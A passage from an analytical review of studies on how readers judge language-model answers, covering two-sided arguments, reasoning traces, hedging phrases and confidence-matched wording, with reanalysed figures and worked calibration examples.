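*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that lead people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The first group includes sources, as well as two-sided arguments, which let readers reach their own conclusions.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, two-sided arguments raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. Both differences were statistically significant.

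A numerical example shows why the second side can help. Suppose a model writes a convincing case for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A reader who starts at even odds and sees a convincing case should then put the chance that the answer is right at only 53%. Now suppose the model can also write a convincing case against 70% of its wrong answers but only 40% of its right ones. If the case in favour is convincing and the case against is weak, the odds (treating the two cases as independent) are

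$$\frac{0.9\times0.6}{0.8\times0.3}=2.25$$

or a 69% chance that the answer is right. If both cases are convincing, the chance is 39%. The case in favour tells the reader little because it nearly always sounds good, while the quality of the case against varies more with the truth.

Participants' stated reasons fit this account. About 42% said they compared the strength of the two sides. Another 27% said they relied on agreement between the two sides. ChatGPT sometimes gave the same verdict in both explanations, even though the prompt had told it to argue for opposite ones.

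Showing readers explanations for and against a claim fails when the model invents a fact for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time for wins. ChatGPT wrote that he ranked third in its supporting explanation and fifth in its refuting one. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which is right by comparing the two, and some participants chose the wrong one.

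### Reasoning traces and justifications

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested two-sided arguments again in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, along with the reasoning traces of a newer model, DeepSeek-R1. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers wanted people who could follow the explanations but rarely solve the problems.

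Each participant saw eight problems, of which DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. One group saw only R1's answers. The other four groups also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, a justification of the answer by DeepSeek V3, and arguments by V3 for and against the answer. The AUCs in the table were calculated from the two acceptance rates.

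| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.531 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.580 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.575 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.605 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.604 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The results for justifications are consistent with the first claim, since they raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. The results for traces are inconsistent with it, because traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Traces therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much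 as two-sided arguments did. Summaries also helped, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

The two-sided group accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the differences are uncertain. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so two of them could differ by up to about 14 points through chance alone. Accepted wrong answers fell by only 7 points, and the researchers report no significance tests with these results. Only the increases in accepted right answers, for traces and justifications, are about large enough to distinguish from chance.

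Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found justifications helpful 83% of the time and traces only 57%, although another model had written the justifications afterwards without any record of how R1 had worked. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). They may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept its answer.

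### What the second side costs

Two-sided arguments take longer to read. The prompt in the exam study allowed up to 250 words for a justification and 250 for each side of a two-sided argument. The reader must also choose between the sides, and a case against a right answer can mislead. When R1 solved one calculus problem correctly, the case against its answer mainly listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who can't do the calculation may not realise that R1 had made none of them.

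Whether this cost is worth paying depends on how often the model is right. Let *p* be the share of right answers. With the accuracies measured by Si and colleagues, two-sided arguments lead to more correct judgements than one-sided explanations only if

$$0.73\,p+0.56\,(1-p)>0.87\,p+0.35\,(1-p)$$

which holds when *p* is below 0.60. The same calculation for two-sided arguments and justifications in the exam study gives a limit of 0.64. R1 was right on exactly half of the problems in that study, a proportion that favours two-sided arguments. If a model is right 90% of the time and readers respond as they did to ChatGPT's explanations, seeing both sides of every answer would lower their accuracy by about ten points.

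Two-sided arguments remain the better choice up to a higher level of model accuracy when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm, they remain better in the fact-checking experiment until the model is right 82% of the time.

The model's internal confidence could help decide when to show the second side. Si and colleagues similarly suggest that a system could show its explanation when that explanation is probably right and source passages when it is probably wrong. This would require good estimates of the model's uncertainty.

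### Which flaws readers notice

Readers can notice flaws in an argument. In the fact-checking experiment, participants who correctly rejected a one-sided explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (41% of cases). One true claim was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false but then confirmed both facts, and a participant noticed the contradiction.

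Kim and colleagues also found that participants relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent than when the explanation was consistent or absent. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained inconsistencies. The inconsistencies had arisen naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in ways that made their wrong answers easier to reject.

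In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or deliberately altered to omit an important step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

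| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most participants noticed contradictions and invented details, and these flaws clearly lowered agreement and trust. Missing steps were much harder to notice, probably because there is nothing on the page to point to. They were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that six current models wrote for similar scenarios.

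Park and colleagues also counted the people who missed a flaw and still rated their agreement or trust at least 5. In the main results, this group was 27.5% for missing steps, 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. An appendix that uses the same definition gives 35% to 42% for missing steps and 9% to 14% for the other two flaws. The 27.5% figure for missing steps seems safer, because the appendix's confidence intervals are narrower than about 100 people per condition would allow. In both sets of figures, missing steps were the flaw that people most often overlooked while still relying on the model.

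People often leave out obvious premises, so a missing step doesn't always make an argument worse. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have considered the omitted step too obvious to mention. Those participants would have had no reason to lower their trust.

The verdict strongly affected whether participants reported an error in the reasoning. When the reasoning was sound, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the scenario's benchmark label, and 27% did if it didn't match. When the reasoning contained a contradiction, the figures were 55% and 82%. A verdict that people probably disagreed with therefore raised error reports by a similar amount in both cases (23 and 27 points), making people more suspicious but little better at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

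Readers are least likely to report errors in a model's reasoning when they already agree with its conclusion. This is a problem for anyone using the reasoning to check the answer, because they may agree with an answer that is convincing but wrong. The effect may be stronger for moral questions than for factual ones, because most people have an opinion on moral questions before they read the model's reasoning.

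### A closing line of certainty or doubt

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller change to visible reasoning in *Seeing the Reasoning*. Their 68 participants each saw six factual questions with a model's answer and its step-by-step rationale. Half of the rationales contained a planted flaw, and the rest were sound. Some rationales ended with a statement that the model was certain of its reasoning, some with a statement that it was hesitant, and some had neither.

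| Property of the rationale | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Closing line of certainty | 96% |
| No closing line | 91% |
| Closing line of doubt | 84% |
| Sound reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |

Participants trusted sound rationales more than flawed ones and accepted more of the answers that came with them. But the closing lines changed acceptance by 12 points, more than the 8-point effect of a planted flaw. It made no significant difference whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay, or only when the participant clicked a button.

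These figures don't show that certainty leads people to accept wrong answers. In the researchers' example, the model correctly says that Miami is not on the West Coast. The flawed rationale first places Miami in California, then puts it on the Atlantic coast and reaches the same correct conclusion. If the other questions followed this pattern, people were always right to accept the answer, and a closing line of doubt made them reject more correct answers. Every rationale also appeared with all three endings across the experiment, so the ending didn't indicate how reliable the rationale was.

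When Park and colleagues changed the tone of the reasoning itself, with words such as "clearly" or "might", they detected no effect on agreement or trust, but participants reported errors in 40.5% of confident texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of hedged ones. These rates appear to include texts with sound reasoning, because their average of 46% is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% for flawed reasoning alone. Some of the drop in reported errors for confident texts may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, although the effect of tone was strongest when steps were missing.

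The two experiments may have produced different results on trust because their designs differed. Sun, Wei and colleagues showed every participant all three endings, which invites comparison, and the endings explicitly stated how certain the model was. Each participant in the moral-scenario experiment saw only one text and so had no other wording to compare it with.

Real reasoning traces contain many expressions of doubt, such as "But wait", and readers may take them as warnings. In *ReTrace* (2025), a study of visual displays for traces, some participants became more doubtful after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations. The questions were easy to verify, and people who read the raw trace judged the answer correctly in 17 of 18 cases, so the doubts did little harm.

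Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined whether expressions of doubt indicate that an answer is wrong. They used GPT-4o to label more than 15,000 responses from 15 small open-weight models. Among the text-only models, responses that voiced doubt were right 14 percentage points less often than the others, probably in large part because models voice doubt more often on hard questions. When the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B answered the same mathematics problems eight times each, traces with and without doubt reached the right answer about equally often. Traces in which the model corrected itself did so 27 points more often than those without self-correction.

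GPT-4o had access to the correct answer while labelling, which may have influenced its labels. But if the comparison is sound, a reader who loses confidence whenever this model hesitates or corrects itself will often doubt answers that are correct. Those hesitations and corrections could still help readers judge which of several questions were hard for the model.

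## How readers interpret hedges

A hedge such as "I am not sure" has no fixed numerical value, so each reader must decide what probability it stands for. In Experiment 2 by Steyvers and colleagues, perceived confidence rose from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" and again to "I am sure". Both increases had Bayes factors above 100 for each of the three models. The answers were the same for all three phrases, so the wording alone changed the ratings.

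The models' wording often went beyond the opening phrase. In the "not sure" versions, they added doubts such as "further research may be required to confirm this". Only the hedge-only versions isolate the effect of the phrase, but the Bayes factors combine all three lengths.

The researchers measured agreement between readers by averaging each participant's ratings for each of the nine versions (three phrases at three lengths), then correlating these nine averages between every pair of participants. The mean correlation was 0.55 for both GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 0.34 for GPT-4o mini's trivia answers. Participants may have known some of the trivia answers, which would have made their averages depend more on which questions they saw.

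Each average comes from only four or five ratings, and the resulting noise lowers the correlations. But a correlation doesn't measure differences in level. One person's averages could run from 0.2 to 0.5 and another's from 0.6 to 0.9 and still correlate perfectly, even though the first person would doubt almost every answer the second believed.

### From a phrase to a number

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, measured how much confidence readers infer from hedges. They showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought this was, in steps of five from 0 to 100. Participants knew nothing about the boss, so they had to base their answers on the phrase expressing uncertainty. Each person rated 14 such phrases twice, in different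 sentences.

As a group, people ranked the phrases consistently, but individuals differed widely in the numbers they gave them. The middle half of the ratings for a phrase spanned 15 points on average, and a typical person's average for a phrase was about nine points away from the group's. Two people who read the same phrase chose the same number only about 18% of the time. Agreement was much higher for some phrases than for others. On the same task, GPT-4 matched 61% of people's ratings for "almost certain" but only 15% for "possible".

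The researchers excluded five people whose ratings barely followed the overall order of the phrases. This makes the order look slightly more consistent than it was, but five out of 99 people can't have made much difference.

A spread of this size limits how well calibrated readers can be. Suppose 70% of the answers a model calls "likely" are right, and readers on average take "likely" to mean 70%. A typical reader would still be off by about nine points, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09. That is nearly as large as the ECE of 0.104 Steyvers and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5's internal confidence. Some of the nine points may come from people's own inconsistency, since each person rated a phrase only twice.

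### Similar phrases and reliance

Phrases that look almost interchangeable can lead readers to different decisions. In a simulated trivia task, Zhou and colleagues measured how the opening phrase of an answer affected the number of people who relied on it.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
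| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be due to chance, but the 32-point difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" probably isn't.

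Almost nobody relied on an answer that began with "not 100% sure", although the phrase is literally true of someone who is 95% sure. People rely on an answer when their estimate of its chance of being right passes some threshold, so low reliance does not mean that readers thought the answer was almost certainly wrong. If nearly all readers took the phrase to mean a 40% chance but wanted at least 50%, almost none would rely on the answer. Reliance can therefore go from almost 0% to almost 100% while readers' estimates change much less.

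The chat models that Zhou and colleagues tested hedged most often with "I'm not sure" (2,338 times), followed by "I'm not entirely sure" (748 times). Both phrases reduced reliance to less than 10% when combined with "maybe". A model that uses these phrases for mild doubt may lead readers to reject answers that are probably right.

### Phrases with official definitions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines its uncertainty phrases as numerical probabilities, so "virtually certain" means above 99%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how lay people understand these phrases, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages.

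According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news report on the study, only 27% of about 10,000 people interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases as the IPCC does. Giving people the numerical definitions raised this to 40%. Most people underestimated the high probabilities and overestimated the low ones. This pattern keeps the phrases in the same order but narrows the differences between them.

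The IPCC's definitions may be partly to blame, because few people reserve "virtually certain" for probabilities above 99% in ordinary speech. The 27% figure also has no direct counterpart for chatbots, because they normally have no published definitions to compare with readers' interpretations. But the modest improvement from 27% to 40% suggests that much of the disagreement would remain even with published definitions.

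Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors put a narrower range beside a phrase when the data justify it. If "likely" normally means 60% to 85%, an author could write "Likely (65%–75%)". He expected his proposed changes to help across cultures and languages. A chatbot could use the same format, though the range would help only if the model's probabilities were well calibrated.

Translation could add to the disagreement. All participants in Belem and colleagues' study lived in the United States, and the researchers caution that the meanings of "probable" and "very likely" may differ significantly between English and Chinese. A model that translated its hedges word for word could convey a different probability in each language.

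### Readers' own beliefs

FERN reports that one of the climate study's researchers said people's opinions coloured their interpretations. Belem and colleagues tested for such an effect with neutral facts. They gave another 89 people sentences about easy trivia, half of it false. In one example, a speaker believes that Mars is probably the nearest planet to the sun. A reader who knows that the nearest planet is Mercury should still report how likely the speaker thinks it is to be Mars.

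People did this almost as well as before. The chance that their number matched that of a randomly chosen person from the first group fell from 17.6% to 16.7%. Opinions seemed to matter more for climate change than for the order of the planets, perhaps because climate change is more divisive.

Chatbot users, by contrast, want to know whether the answer is right. A user who knows the answer is Mercury should think Mars very unlikely to be right when the chatbot says "it's probably Mars", however they interpret "probably".

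When interpreting hedges, language models were worse than people at separating what a speaker believed from what they themselves knew. Their chance of matching the number a person gave fell by an average of 4.3 points across ten models. The six models that matched people best gave numbers seven points lower for false statements than for true ones, and the difference was 49.5 points for the hedge "possible".

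When a model summarises someone else's hedged statement, it can change how certain the statement sounds. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies in which scientists called their findings "probable". For the finding that humans are the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the finding that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline is closer to the truth about vaccines, but a reader of both headlines would not know that the scientists had used the same word.

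The results also matter for research that uses language models to judge wording, as Liu and colleagues did to measure decisiveness. Seven of the ten models matched the group's ratings better than individual people did, so a model can be a good substitute for the average reader. But a model's ratings don't show how much readers disagree. The middle half of GPT-4's ratings for a phrase spanned about one point, compared with 15 for people.

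*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a hedge as a distribution of the probabilities that different readers might assign to it. Two hedges can therefore have the same average probability but differ in how much readers agree about them. This approach fits the human data better than a single number does. However, language models rather than people rated the phrases in the paper's lexicon, so the lexicon may overstate how much human readers agree.

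### First-person and impersonal hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied what people do with hedged answers when they are free to check them. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes/no medical questions using any sources they liked. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed to a fictional "AI system A". Four of the eight answers were wrong.

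One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which questions would get hedged answers, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
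|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Own final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The agreement figure for people without AI is how often they reached the same answer as the AI on their own. Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and confidence and significantly raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges changed all three in the same directions, but not significantly.

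Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the system. But agreement fell more within the impersonal group, from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones, a significant drop. Within the first-person group, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

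First-person hedges may have made people warier of the system as a whole. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the group shown first-person hedges answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the group shown impersonal hedges and 33.0% in the group shown no hedges.

Participants' explanations of the hedges fit this interpretation. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed them to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% versus 41.3%). A reader who blames the AI rather than the question has reason to doubt its other answers too.

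Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges and cites this experiment. One of its examples, "I am 60% confident that…", is a kind of phrase the experiment did not include. The page also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

### Hedges on right answers

The hedges in this experiment raised participants' accuracy even though they were assigned at random. Participants could search the internet, and those in the first-person group reported doing so for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The hedges seem to have helped mainly by prompting people to check. Checking often helped because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

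An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows how often people's own final answers were correct.

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Hedges helped people reject wrong answers but also led them to reject some right ones. Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. By these figures, putting an impersonal hedge on every answer improves people's accuracy only if

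$$15.2\,(1-p)>11.7\,p$$

which holds when *p* is below about 0.57. The limit for first-person hedges is about 0.74. If the AI were right 90% of the time, impersonal hedges on every answer would lower people's accuracy by about nine points and first-person hedges by about two. These are rough estimates, since they rest on four questions of each kind and assume that people would respond to constant hedging as they did to occasional hedging.

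### What a plain statement conveys

How much readers can learn from an unhedged answer depends on when the model would have hedged. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Then 40% of its hedged answers are right, compared with 90% of its unhedged ones. If the model instead hedges the same share of its answers, a fifth, at random, 80% of both kinds are right. Readers then can't use its wording to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, and the same is true if it hedges every answer or none.

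Some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment took the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty. One wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." When the AI gave a right answer without a hedge, people who saw hedges on other answers were correct 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 88.5% for people who never saw hedges. The contrast between hedged and unhedged answers could have had a small effect, but people who saw hedges were no more likely than those who never did to accept wrong answers that had no hedge.

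Users may need long experience with a model to learn how informative its hedges are. Kim and colleagues' participants answered eight questions in one session, and the researchers note that people may behave differently with repeated use. If a model hedges constantly, users might learn to ignore the hedges or stop using the model. One participant in the first-person group called the system "very non-committal". A few participants thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or because the AI was not allowed to give medical advice. Someone who believes this has little reason to treat a hedge as a sign that a particular answer is doubtful.

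### Ranking answers and judging a single one

Disagreement about the meaning of hedges harms calibration much more than discrimination. Suppose a model labels ten answers "not sure", of which three are right, ten "somewhat sure", of which six are right, and ten "sure", of which nine are right. Three readers interpret these labels differently.

| Reader | "Not sure" | "Somewhat sure" | "Sure" | ECE | AUC |
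|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

All three readers rank the answers the same way, so they have the same AUC. If each could check only ten answers, they would all choose the ten marked "not sure" and find seven of the 12 errors. Their rankings match because the phrases clearly differ in strength. With "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", readers might not agree on which is stronger.

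The order of the phrases does little to help someone who asks a single medical question and has no other answers to compare. Reader B would give an answer marked "not sure" a 50% chance of being right, while reader C would give it 20%, so they might reasonably decide differently about whether to see a doctor.

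## Choosing the wording by the model's confidence

Hedges change how strongly readers believe an answer, but they help readers find errors only if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues propose a simple rule for placing them there. It compares the model's internal confidence in its answer, *p*, with two thresholds, *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub>, and selects one of the three phrases from Experiment 2:

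$$s=\begin{cases}\text{not sure} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{sure} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

A second prompt gives the model the question and its answer and tells it to explain why it is not sure, somewhat sure or sure.

The thresholds for GPT-3.5 were 0.65 and 0.75. In the opening example, the model gave option C a probability of 0.46, which is below 0.65, so the reader would see an explanation beginning "I am not sure that the answer is [C]" instead of the one that produced a rating of 0.95. The explanation would begin "I am somewhat sure" at a probability of 0.70 and "I am sure" at 0.80.

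PaLM2's thresholds were 0.50 and 0.70, and GPT-4o mini's were 0.50 and 0.60. The middle bands are narrow, so most answers get one of the two outer phrases, each of which covers a wide range of confidence. A trivia answer with a P(True) of 0.18 and one with 0.48 both get "I am not sure", although by the model's own estimate the first is probably wrong and the second is almost as likely to be right as wrong.

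### Readers' scores with matched wording

Steyvers and colleagues applied the rule to the ratings from Experiment 2 and from Experiment 3, in which 40 people saw explanations from GPT-3.5 and 41 saw explanations from PaLM2. For Experiment 3, the researchers gave each model its default explanations from Experiment 1 and told it to rewrite them as if it were not sure, somewhat sure or very sure. The resulting wording was less uniform than the fixed openings of Experiment 2.

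| Model and questions | Measure | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording (Experiment 2) | Readers, matched wording (Experiment 3) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | ECE | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.104 |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | AUC | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.678 | 0.751 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | ECE | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | AUC | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.746 |
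| GPT-4o mini, trivia | ECE | 0.165 | 0.111 | – | 0.141 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | AUC | 0.593 | 0.689 | – | 0.781 |

Readers' calibration and discrimination improved in every case. In Experiment 2, matching the wording to the model's confidence closed about 70% of the calibration gap and 65% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5. For PaLM2, it closed about half of the calibration gap and a third of the discrimination gap. The Bayes factors for the increase in AUC were above 100 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and 6.48 for PaLM2. However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

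Readers still overestimated the multiple-choice answers. Applying the earlier limits to the new overconfidence errors (0.107 for GPT-3.5 and 0.168 for PaLM2) gives an average overestimate of 6 to 15 points for GPT-3.5, compared with 18 to 26 for default explanations. For PaLM2, the overestimate is 11 to 23 points, compared with 17 to 29.

On trivia, readers' expected calibration error (ECE) fell below the model's, which made the calibration gap negative. GPT-4o mini's probabilities were mostly too low, but readers saw only a phrase and had to interpret it. Suppose the answers the model labels "not sure" have an average probability of 0.25, but 40% of them are right. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 0.4 is better calibrated on those answers than the model. The comparison also favours the readers because the researchers chose the thresholds partly to lower the readers' ECE and did not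 recalibrate the model's probabilities.

Some of the remaining discrimination gap is unavoidable with only three phrases, because readers can't distinguish between answers that use the same phrase. For example, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly between 0.25 and 1 would have an AUC of 0.77. With GPT-3.5's thresholds, a reader who relied only on the phrases would have an AUC of 0.72. Readers of GPT-3.5's explanations reached 0.694, so they may have been getting most of the information that three phrases can convey.

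### Matching after the fact

No participant in these experiments used an assistant that followed the rule. In Experiment 2, the researchers rotated the phrases across questions regardless of the model's confidence. They applied the rule afterwards, keeping a rating only if the participant had seen the phrase that the rule would have selected. For an answer with a confidence of 0.46, they would keep only the ratings of people who had read "I am not sure". UC Irvine's announcement describes the wording as "linked to the LLM's internal confidence", but the researchers made that link only when they selected the ratings.

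Because the three phrases were used equally often, only about a third of the ratings are kept. The 60 people who saw GPT-3.5's explanations gave 2,400 ratings, so about 800 remain, or 13 per person. An ECE computed from fewer ratings tends to be higher, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy within each bin count as error. In this respect, discarding ratings makes the rule look slightly worse.

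Computer scientists use the same method to evaluate recommendation systems without deploying them. Li, Chu and colleagues tested it on data from Yahoo's front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010). To evaluate a new rule for choosing news stories, the method counts only the visits where the rule would have picked the story the visitor actually saw. Li and colleagues prove that these visits give an unbiased estimate of the rule's performance if the original stories were chosen at random and the visits are independent of one another.

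Experiment 2 roughly meets the first condition, since the phrases rotated. It may not meet the second, because a person's rating of one answer can depend on the phrases used in earlier answers. Someone who reads "I am sure" before an obviously wrong answer may take the phrase less seriously afterward. An assistant that followed the rule would give readers fewer such experiences. *Learning to Trust*, a 2026 study by Steyvers and a colleague, found that people learn from repeated experience how far to trust an AI's confidence signals. The simulation may therefore understate the benefit for regular users who find out which answers were right.

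It could also overstate the benefit for occasional users, because participants saw all three phrases in one session and the differences stood out. In the moral-scenario experiment by Park and colleagues, where each person read only one text, whether the tone was confident or hedged had no detectable effect on trust. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question may pay less attention to "I am not sure" than these participants did.

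### Tuning the thresholds

Steyvers and colleagues chose the thresholds with a grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the best one. They scored each combination on readers' AUC and ECE, giving ECE a third of the weight of AUC. Both thresholds could range from 0.25 to 1 for multiple choice and from 0 to 1 for trivia. They ran the search separately for each model and experiment, then reported results on the same ratings they had used in the search. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the winning combination partly fits chance features of those ratings.

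Their sensitivity analysis suggests that luck explains only a small part of the improvement. Across all the threshold combinations they tried for GPT-3.5 in Experiment 2, readers' average AUC was 0.649 and their average ECE was 0.203. An average pair of thresholds achieved more than half of the best pair's improvement. The averages include poor choices, such as thresholds so high that nearly every answer would get "I am not sure", so a sensible pair fixed in advance should do better than average. For 52% of the combinations, the evidence that the AUC had improved was at least moderate (a Bayes factor above 3).

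This concern matters most for PaLM2, because its Bayes factor in Experiment 2 was only 6.48 even with the best thresholds. Its AUC of 0.689 in Experiment 3 is reassuring because that experiment used different people and newly worded explanations, but the researchers tuned the thresholds there too. Anyone could check this with the public data by choosing thresholds on half of the questions and scoring them on the other half.

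### Lower confidence or better discrimination

The scores for default wording came from Experiment 1, which had different participants and used explanations without hedges. Two of the three phrases in Experiment 2 express some doubt. Readers of the multiple-choice explanations had been overconfident, so hedges could have lowered their ECE regardless of which explanations the researchers added them to.

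The texts in Experiment 2 were also shorter on average. A third gave no reasons and another third were deliberately brief, and readers believe such answers less. Length can't explain the whole improvement, because Experiment 3 did not vary it and its ECEs were still well below those for default wording. But part of the improvement could come from the general effect of hedging. One could measure that part by computing the ECE of all the ratings in Experiment 2, including the mismatched ones.

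To raise the AUC, the wording has to lower the ratings of wrong answers relative to right ones, which requires hedges to appear more often on wrong answers. A general drop in confidence can't explain the higher AUC, because lowering every rating equally leaves their order unchanged.

The unmatched ratings from Experiment 2 support this. Before the researchers discarded anything, the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for hedge-only answers. After they matched the wording to the model's confidence, it rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 for the three models. The ratings came from the same people reading the same texts, so differences between the participants in Experiments 1 and 2 can't explain the increase.

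Ties can't explain the improvement either. The printed AUC formula counts ties as zero, so a wider spread of ratings could raise the AUC by itself. But randomly placed hedges also spread the ratings, and the AUC stayed low.

The randomly placed hedges are a weak baseline, though, because they added noise that default explanations don't have. The AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60 from Experiment 1 are a better one for estimating the practical benefit, even though they come from different participants.

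### When the argument changes with the hedge

The low-confidence prompts in Experiment 2 produced reasons for doubt as well as a hedge. GPT-3.5's short explanation of the cart question ended by naming a different answer. A participant who gives a low rating after reading it may be reacting to the contradiction instead of the hedge. It's also unclear which of the two answers the participant is rating.

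This problem could exaggerate the benefit of matched hedges, because the rule puts such texts on the answers that are most often wrong. Experiment 3 provides a check, since its prompt started from the default explanation. The low-confidence version of the cart explanation begins "I am not entirely sure, but I believe the answer is [A] Velocity" and then repeats the original argument almost word for word. The medium-confidence version hedges only near the end, where it says that, based on the model's understanding, the answer "should be" A.

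Readers' AUC improved in Experiment 3, and the arguments barely changed if the other rewritten explanations were similar. The gain for GPT-3.5 was nearly as large as in Experiment 2, and the gain for PaLM2 was larger. Rewriting also seems safer for a real assistant, because a model that has to explain its doubts may invent bad ones or contradict its own answer.

### Readers who saw matched wording from the start

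The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues comes closest to a live test. Participants judged recorded moves, but each person saw messages that followed a single wording policy throughout. In three groups of 42 people, the messages included a precise description of the piece the model had placed.

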